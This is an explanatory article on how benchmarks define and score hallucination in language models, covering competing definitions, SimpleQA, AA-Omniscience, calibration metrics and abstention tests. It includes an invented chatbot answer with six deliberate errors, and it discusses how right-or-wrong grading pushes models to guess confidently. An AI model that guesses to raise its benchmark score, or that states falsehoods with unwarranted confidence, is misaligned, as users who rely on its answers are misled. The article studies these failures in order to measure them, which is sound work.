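# How evaluation frameworks measure hallucination and unreliability in generative AI

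## What counts as an error, and what an evaluation consists of

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is plausible output that is false or lacks support. The term applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. A model may give a wrong date, misreport a document the user provided, cite a book that doesn't exist, or contradict itself when asked the same question twice. Researchers began to measure such errors in machine translation and automatic summaries in the late 2010s. They now also measure them in general-purpose chatbots and in products for schools, hospitals and law firms.

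An evaluation framework is a repeatable procedure for measuring hallucination and unreliability. An evaluator runs a system on a fixed set of tasks, marks the output and combines the marks into a score. The many existing frameworks often produce conflicting scores because their designers disagree about what a hallucination is. The term itself is also disputed. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) recounts that computer-vision researchers used it first, for something useful, such as filling in the missing parts of an image. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses "confabulation" instead. A footnote in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the objection that "hallucination" treats software as if it were human.

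### Why a language model can write fluent falsehoods

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve these predictions across an enormous collection of text. To produce an answer, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. No step looks up facts. A statement that occurs often in the training text, such as the name of France's capital, is usually right because the correct word is also by far the most probable one. For the date of a minor battle that the training text barely mentions, the software still has to pick a token. The likely candidates all look like years, so a sentence with the wrong date reads as smoothly as a true one. NIST therefore describes confabulation as a natural result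 of the way generative models work.

Thin coverage in the training text is one of several causes of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also lists contradictory or noisy training text and faults in the model's design and training. It cites an experiment in which teaching a model new facts late in training made it more prone to hallucinate. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument that tests also reward guessing when they give no credit for "I don't know". Giving a model a search engine or a document helps a good deal with factual questions. But the model only uses the added text as further input for its predictions, and Liu and colleagues point out that it can still misread the text or fail to resolve a conflict between the text and what it learned in training.

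### The five parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has tasks, a system set up in a particular way, a reference, a grader and a metric. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the model stays the same.

The tasks are the questions to answer, the documents to summarise or the conversations to continue. Their selection can strongly affect the final percentage. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, put 1,153 Arabic questions to 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then added 500 new questions aimed at the weaknesses they had seen. On the final 827, the share of answers with a factual hallucination ran from 25% for GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, to 85% for Noon, a small Arabic model. These figures compare the models on hard questions and do not estimate how often an Arabic speaker with everyday questions will meet a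 falsehood.

The system includes the model, its instructions, any documents or search tool, and settings such as the amount of randomness in the choice of each token. In a closed-book test, the model has no documents or search tool and must answer from memory. The same model with a search engine is a different system for purposes of measurement. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks (shared standard tests), goes further and treats hallucination as a property of the whole configuration of input, output, available evidence and unit of marking, rather than of the model.

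The reference is whatever the grader treats as correct. It may be a stored answer, a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the training data. Liu and colleagues show how much hangs on it. A prompt contains the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination, since it contradicts the text. One who studies general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues therefore ask designers to state what counts as true (the reference world, $W$), which part of it the model can see, and which source wins when sources disagree (the conflict policy, $P$). Let $C(y)$ be the set of claims in an output $y$, written in reply to an input $x$, and let $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ be the verdict on a claim $c$: true, false or unknown.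 Their definition is then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

Under Liu and colleagues' formula, one false claim is enough for an output to count as an error. A claim that nobody can check counts as unknown, which is more lenient than several of the schemes below. The formula doesn't specify how to split an output into claims, and they concede that this remains the designer's choice.

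The grader, which applies the reference, can be a person, a program that compares strings of characters, or another language model (a model grader). If several people grade, the framework needs a rule for combining their judgments. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three people read each summary and counted a hallucination only if all three had marked at least one word in common. A looser rule would have produced the same count or a higher one.

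Finally, a metric turns the verdicts into a number. The usual metric is a hallucination rate, the share of output that is wrong or unsupported. This may be a share of questions, attempted answers, sentences or atomic claims (statements small enough to be true or false by themselves). If each of ten answers contains ten atomic claims, one of them false, the rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer.

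### Six kinds of error in one answer

An invented case makes the kinds of error easier to tell apart. A pupil gives a study assistant a textbook chapter and asks what happened in the Great Fire of London. According to the chapter, the fire began in September 1665 (a misprint for 1666), burned for four days and destroyed about 13,200 houses. The chapter adds that records list six deaths and that the true number may be higher. It does not mention St Paul's Cathedral. The assistant replies:

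> (1) The Great Fire of London began in September 1665. (2) It burned for ten days. (3) It destroyed the old St Paul's Cathedral. (4) Tarrowby's book *The Bakers' Fire* puts the loss at about 13,200 houses. (5) St Paul's may have come through the fire, though I am not certain. (6) Six people died, without any doubt.

Sentence 1 is a factual error because it disagrees with established facts about the world. The assistant copied the chapter correctly, but the chapter is wrong. Agreement with the world is called factuality, and agreement with the supplied document or instructions is called faithfulness, so sentence 1 is faithful but not factual.

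Sentence 2 contradicts the supplied material, since the chapter gives four days. It is also a factual error. The kinds of error overlap, so a framework that assigns each error to only one category needs a rule for such cases.

Sentence 3 is an unsupported addition, meaning that the supplied material neither supports nor contradicts it. It is true, since the fire did destroy the medieval cathedral, but a teacher who wanted answers from the chapter alone would still mark it as an error.

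Sentence 4 gives the right number of houses but cites an invented source, a book that does not exist. The chapter itself would have served as the source. A related error is the misused source, where the cited work is real but does not support the statement.

Sentence 5 is an inconsistency because it contradicts sentence 3. A system is also inconsistent if it gives incompatible answers when a user asks the same question twice.

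Sentence 6 shows misplaced confidence. Six is the recorded figure, but "without any doubt" goes beyond the evidence. Graders can sometimes spot this in a single sentence, but to measure it properly they need many answers, so that they can check calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Where the main schemes draw the line

Maynez and colleagues studied summaries of BBC news articles, using each article as the reference for its summary. They count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the article. The hallucination is intrinsic if it garbles information in the article, and extrinsic if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the article. Ji and colleagues defined the two types in the wording that later work usually quotes. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified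 from it. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, when the source gives 2019.

The same error can be intrinsic under one of these wordings and extrinsic under the other. One summary in the BBC study called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The article named Khan as a likely candidate and left open whether he had ever held the office. Maynez and colleagues count the phrase as intrinsic because it misuses material from the article, but it looks extrinsic by the test of contradiction.

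Both groups use "hallucination" in an older sense that doesn't imply falsehood, and accept that an extrinsic hallucination can be true. Maynez and colleagues defend true additions that improve a summary, while Ji and colleagues report that most researchers treat them with caution.

The scheme fits chatbots poorly, because users often ask questions without supplying a source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations either contradict real-world facts, such as the claim that Edison developed the first practical telephone, or can't be verified from any available source, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of a "Parisian tiger". Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction (the model answers a question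 it was asked to translate), from the supplied text (a summary misstates where the text says the Nile begins), or from the model's own reasoning (a solution goes from 2*x* = 8 to *x* = 3).

Bang and colleagues object that this arrangement mixes hallucination with factuality. Their benchmark, HalluLens, defines hallucination only in relation to what the model had access to. Output that is inconsistent with the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination. Output that is inconsistent with the training data, and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes, is an extrinsic hallucination, which changes the earlier meaning of "extrinsic". In one of their examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games have taken place. Bang and colleagues do not call this wrong answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the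 training data, but Huang and colleagues' scheme classes it as a factual contradiction. In another example, a supplied document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks what the document says, and the model answers Paris. This answer is factually true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Their argument for the split is practical. A model that declines to answer when its training data don't cover a question hallucinates less without gaining any knowledge, and newer documents can correct outdated facts that were never hallucinations. A single measure of progress would not distinguish these two improvements. Most developers do not disclose their training data, as NIST notes in its discussion of privacy, so an outside grader can rarely check an answer against it. Bang and colleagues instead write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most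 advanced models have trained on it. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, so no training text can support an answer.

NIST has the broadest definition. It uses "confabulation" to mean the confident presentation of erroneous or false content, and extends the term to output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same context. It also includes invented citations and chains of reasoning. This breadth is convenient for an institution that wants to list its risks, but less convenient for counting errors, because NIST gives no rule for how confident a statement must be.

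*HalluScore* also differs from the other schemes in how it treats confidence. Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported statement about the world that the model presents as fact, and they count any other incorrect output as an ordinary error. A wrong answer that admits doubt is therefore an ordinary error. They tell annotators not to count "I don't know" or a cautious answer as a hallucination, but to count an answer that relies on a phrase such as "many people believe". If the main answer is right but is followed by a false detail, annotators record no hallucination and mark the detail separately as a partial hallucination. A model could thus lower its hallucination rate by hedging, without giving any more correct answers.

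Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show how large that effect can be. They also reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again in different words and under different settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation", a much narrower meaning than NIST's. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they don't count the error as a hallucination. In closed-book tests of two small open models, 98% of the questions the models first got wrong counted as hallucinations when every instruction demanded an answer. The share fell to 68% when the researchers added one instruction that invited "I don't know".

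Most papers still do not use the term this strictly. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

### One answer, two rates

The table applies two of these schemes to the study assistant's answer. Under the older scheme, the grader checks whether the chapter supports each sentence. Under *HalluScore*'s rules, the grader checks whether each sentence presents a falsehood about the world as fact.

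| Sentence | Kind of error | Maynez and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Began in 1665 | Factual error | No hallucination (matches the chapter) | Hallucination |
| 2. Burned for ten days | Contradiction of supplied material | Intrinsic hallucination | Hallucination |
| 3. Destroyed St Paul's | Unsupported addition | Extrinsic hallucination | No hallucination (true) |
| 4. Tarrowby's book | Invented source | Extrinsic hallucination | Hallucination |
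| 5. St Paul's may have survived | Inconsistency | Extrinsic hallucination | Ordinary error (hedged) |
| 6. Six deaths, without any doubt | Misplaced confidence | Intrinsic hallucination | Hallucination |
| Rate by sentence | | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The two schemes disagree on sentences 1, 3 and 5, half of the answer, which is more than the totals suggest. Sentence 6 is a judgement call, and a grader who accepts six as the recorded figure and ignores the tone would reduce the right-hand total to three. The results also depend on the unit counted. Alansari and Luqman label whole answers, so the sentence-by-sentence count adapts their rules. With whole answers as the unit, both schemes would probably give the same rate, one out of one.

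Other schemes would classify these sentences differently. Sentence 1 is a factual contradiction in Huang and colleagues' categories. Under HalluLens, it is a factuality failure rather than a hallucination, because the assistant followed its input. Sentence 3 agrees with the training data, so it is not an extrinsic hallucination under HalluLens. But HalluLens also describes intrinsic hallucination as including content that the input does not support, so a strict grader could label the sentence intrinsic. Sentence 5 meets NIST's definition because it contradicts an earlier statement in the same reply, but *HalluScore* would not count it because it is hedged.

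Real measurements also vary with the definition of hallucination. In the 2020 BBC study, the best of four summarising systems hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries when the article was the only reference. When the researchers also accepted summaries whose additions were factually correct, 65.3% failed. The same change narrowed the gap between two of the weaker systems from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4, so the definition alone could determine which one a reader prefers. Judged only against the articles, 76.9% of the journalists' own opening sentences contained hallucinations, a higher rate than the best system's. The researchers presumed those sentences to be true, so this rate should not be read as a measure of falsehood.

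Even when evaluations agree on what a hallucination is, their scores can differ because they mark and count errors differently. Belikova and Rykov took a single prediction of where the errors lie in a text and scored it against annotations made by character, word, named entity and sentence, using the usual metric for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. They also compared the labels of about a dozen benchmarks and found that categories with similar names correspond only loosely, because each depends on the task, the evidence and the annotation rules. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that anyone comparing results from different benchmarks is partly comparing definitions. A vendor's claim that a product "reduces hallucinations by 40%", an example from Liu and colleagues, is therefore unclear until the vendor specifies the reference,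 the treatment of doubt and the denominator.

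## Short factual questions: scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

The simplest way to test a model's factuality is to give it a closed-book quiz. An evaluator asks several thousand questions with one short answer each and compares every reply with a reference answer. This format avoids many disputes about definitions, because it is usually clear whether a surname or date matches the reference. It is harder to decide how to score an abstention, such as "I don't know", which states nothing false but doesn't answer the question. That decision can change which model ranks first.

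### From popular myths to obscure facts

Some early closed-book tests were designed to find errors that models copy from people. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried their first drafts on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. One possible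 explanation is that larger models imitate their training text more closely and so reproduce more of its superstitions.

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "No comment" to all 817 questions, so they also marked whether each answer was informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

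By 2024 the standard trivia quizzes had become too easy for the leading models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. OpenAI's question writers had to write questions with one indisputable answer (asking "which city" rather than "where"), choose facts that would not change, and link to a web page that supported each answer. They also saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second person answered each question independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and from the mismatches the team estimated that about 3% were still faulty. For example,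 reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

In SimpleQA, a model grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%. To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues take the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and compute their harmonic mean, known as the F-score. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ unattempted questions, it comes to

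$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}.$$

GPT-4o scores 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%, so the F-score puts the model with far more false answers slightly ahead.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by answering when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but the threshold is actually lower. Suppose one question remains and the model would get it right with probability $q$. Answering adds $2q$ to the expected numerator and 2 to the denominator, while declining adds only 1 to the denominator. Answering is better whenever $q$ is more than half the F-score that declining would give, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. To avoid this problem, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for a wrong answer. At $p = 9$, a model scores above zero only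 if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, which none of their models did.

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, and its faults then mattered more. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Nearly a third of all the answers were dates. The team, from Google, reduced the set in stages:

- They kept one question per source page, which left 3,095, and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664.
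- They dropped questions whose source sites restrict the use of their pages by AI companies, which left 1,855.
- They balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218.
- They removed questions with ambiguous wording or conflicting sources, which left 1,073, and then cut the easiest to reach 1,000.

At several of these stages they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This made the test harder, while the cleaning made it easier, and the average score hardly changed. But GPT-4o and two Claude 4 models scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one. Part of that drop may come from choosing questions that had already been missed by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is closely related to the Claude 4 models.

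Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. On a question about the number of United Nations volunteers, SimpleQA's grader had marked 8,333 wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new reference accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted rather than incorrect. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so its results measure only memory and are of little use for judging a chatbot that looks things up.

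### Writing, asking and marking the questions in AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a larger quiz and keeps its results up to date. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original November 2025 version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

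An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative publications, and people reviewed them. Jackson and colleagues chose specialist knowledge that matters at work, whether or not a model is likely to have seen it. A wrong answer is therefore an error against a published source, but it may not be a hallucination as HalluLens uses the term, which is output that doesn't fit the training data. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users, and Wikipedia must support every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data.

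The system then revised or removed ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the Bingham Canyon mine's output at a certain copper price. It also discarded one about when a page of Python documentation was last edited, because that tests knowledge of the page rather than the subject. To keep the quiz hard, Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to select the final set. As with *HalluScore*, the percentages therefore apply only to hard questions. Jackson and colleagues also concede that questions written by GPT-5 may be worded in ways that suit models from the same family.

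Each model receives the topic, the question and an instruction to give only the answer. It also receives an instruction to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. The test partly measures how models respond to this second instruction, since a similar one reduced the number of hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

A grader model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each reply one of four marks. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grader marks the answer as not attempted.

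Close cases depend on the grader's instructions, which are not entirely consistent. Under these instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than required. For software, "1.5" is wrong if the reference is version 1.5.0. Such rules affect few answers in a set of thousands. A later section covers the reliability of model graders more broadly.

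### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Jackson and colleagues compute three scores from the marks. Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

Accuracy treats errors and abstentions the same. The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

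When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It answered about four in five of the remaining 61% of questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up 49% of the whole test, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but declined more often and ranked first, with an index of 4.8. Only two other models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), concluded that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

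Scores have risen steeply since. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and models scored an average of two points lower on it than on the old set. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the time with an index of 48. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and an index (which the company now calls the net score) of 67.

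Those two figures are enough to work out the third. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 79 − 67 = 12% of all Fable's answers are wrong. The model failed to give a correct answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

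| Model and version of the test | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), launch | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, launch | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, launch | 16% | about 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Fable's hallucination rate is more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, yet Haiku gave nearly twice as many wrong answers per hundred questions. This is partly because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable had few of those. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 21 correctly and gave wrong answers to 12 of them, a rate of about 57%.

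The lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8%, for the very small LFM3-1.7B. A small model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question. A model that gets 5 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines the other 87 has a hallucination rate of 8/95, just over 8%, although it is wrong more often than right and its net score is −3. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to at most about 4 in every 100 questions, but it must also leave many unanswered. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, Carbon would beat that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so it must be at least a dozen points less accurate than Fable.

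Even new knowledge can raise a model's hallucination rate, because each question it newly gets right leaves the denominator. Answering more questions correctly can therefore lower a model's score in the company's general ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy in this quiz counts for 10% of that ranking, and 1 minus the hallucination rate for another 5%. A model with 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 refusals in 1,000 questions, which is close to Fable's record, would earn 10.04 of those 15 points. If it answered ten of the refused questions correctly and nothing else changed, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and its score would fall to 10.00.

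The share of a model's answers that are wrong, not counting refusals, is the most useful figure for someone who will rely on them without checking. For Fable, this is about 12 out of 91, or 13%, leaving aside partly correct answers. A model that declines readily may work better in a system that can pass hard questions to a search engine or a person.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

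In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of marking tests helps hallucinations persist. They first show that pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none. Their main example is birthdays, because no pattern connects a person with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof relies on the model's probabilities matching the frequencies in the text, which the usual training objective encourages.

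Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but this has had limited success so far, which Kalai and colleagues blame on tests. They compare a model to a student in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's guess has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing earns $q$ points on average and a blank earns none, so any guess is worth making, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

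Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then beats an abstention exactly when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff q(1-t) > (1-q)\,t \iff q > t.$$

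The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (Kalai and colleagues list 2 points for $t = 0.75$, but their formula gives 3.) At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

AA-Omniscience's index is the case $t = 0.5$. It adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so $t/(1-t) = 1$ and answering raises the expected score when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The index does not fully follow the proposal because its prompt contains no number, only the statement that abstaining is better than a mistake. Kalai and colleagues want the number in the prompt because the right level of caution depends on it. If the threshold is unstated, a test favours models that happen to be as cautious as its scoring rewards.

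Rescoring the SimpleQA Verified results under the rule shows how much the threshold matters. The columns for right and wrong answers give percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right (score at t = 0) | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

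Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by a wide margin when answers are marked only right or wrong, but Claude Opus 4 overtakes it once the threshold passes about 0.57. At 0.75, a program that declined every question would outscore all three models. However, the models were not told about a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had been.

### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem won't disappear as models learn to look things up, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

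Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable and that scoring therefore can't be to blame. They say their proof covers only models fresh from pretraining, and that a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, so a model that never hallucinates must sometimes abstain.

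Kalai and colleagues want confidence thresholds added to mainstream tests, including programming tests. They think building better hallucination tests would achieve little while most of the influential benchmarks still reward guessing, because a model that abstains when it should would keep scoring worse on those benchmarks than models that guess.

They accept that three categories are crude, but argue that an option to abstain still improves on right or wrong alone. A date that is wrong by a day is penalised as much as one that is wrong by a century, and a model can express doubt without saying "I don't know", for example by leaving out a detail or asking a question. The choice of threshold is also partly arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 on their index at launch and come fourth out of 36. The highest actual refusal rate was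 58%. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error, which would lower the threshold to one third.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the mathematics to the behaviour of real models. The calculation shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how far developers train their models to win on leaderboards. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus faced the same public benchmarks and had similar accuracy on AA-Omniscience, yet their hallucination rates were 81% and 48%. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over how often their models hallucinate, however the benchmarks are scored.

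A later version of the paper, retitled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*, adds an experiment that tests how much a model's willingness to guess depends on what the prompt asks for. The researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the paper's code.

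### Checking stated confidence against results

A threshold helps only if the model's confidence is realistic. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 75% of the time, it will answer when the rule says it should decline. Evaluators therefore also measure calibration. The usual method is to ask for a percentage with each answer, group the answers by that percentage and count how many in each group are right. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

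| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 15 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 14 percentage points, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, works on single answers. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated confidence (as a number from 0 to 1), squares the difference and averages over all answers:

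$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(f_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the confidence stated for answer $k$ and $o_k$ is the outcome. A right answer given with 95% confidence adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 100 answers in the table have a Brier score of 0.246. Lower is better, and a model that stated 50% every time would get 0.25, so this model's percentages are hardly better than no information.

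Two sets of confidence scores can have the same calibration error but different Brier scores. In the example, 64 of the 100 answers are right. If the model had stated 64% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If it had stated 75%, 60% and 50% for the three groups, its calibration error would also be zero, and a user could see which answers deserved more trust. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.230 in the first case and 0.221 in the second.

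A strict threshold heavily penalizes poor calibration. At $t = 0.9$, the model in the table would answer only the 40 questions on which its stated confidence is 95%. It would get 30 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 30 − 90 = −60, while abstaining on every question would score 0.

When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage on SimpleQA, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards preferred answers, can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues also estimated confidence from how often a model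 repeats the same answer, which is a form of the consistency testing described later.

Kalai and colleagues propose a test for what they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator asks the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and checks whether the model declines more often, and errs less often, as the threshold rises. The model does not have to state its own confidence as a percentage.

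### Questions that have no definite answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model should decline only when it doesn't know it. Real users also ask questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which a good reply would ask for.

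Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, concerns events after the model's training, leaves out necessary facts or doesn't make clear what the user wants. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers took a standard problem and deleted everything before the final question. They count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by expressing doubt or pointing out what is missing. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. They also found that models generally rarely abstained when they should have answered.

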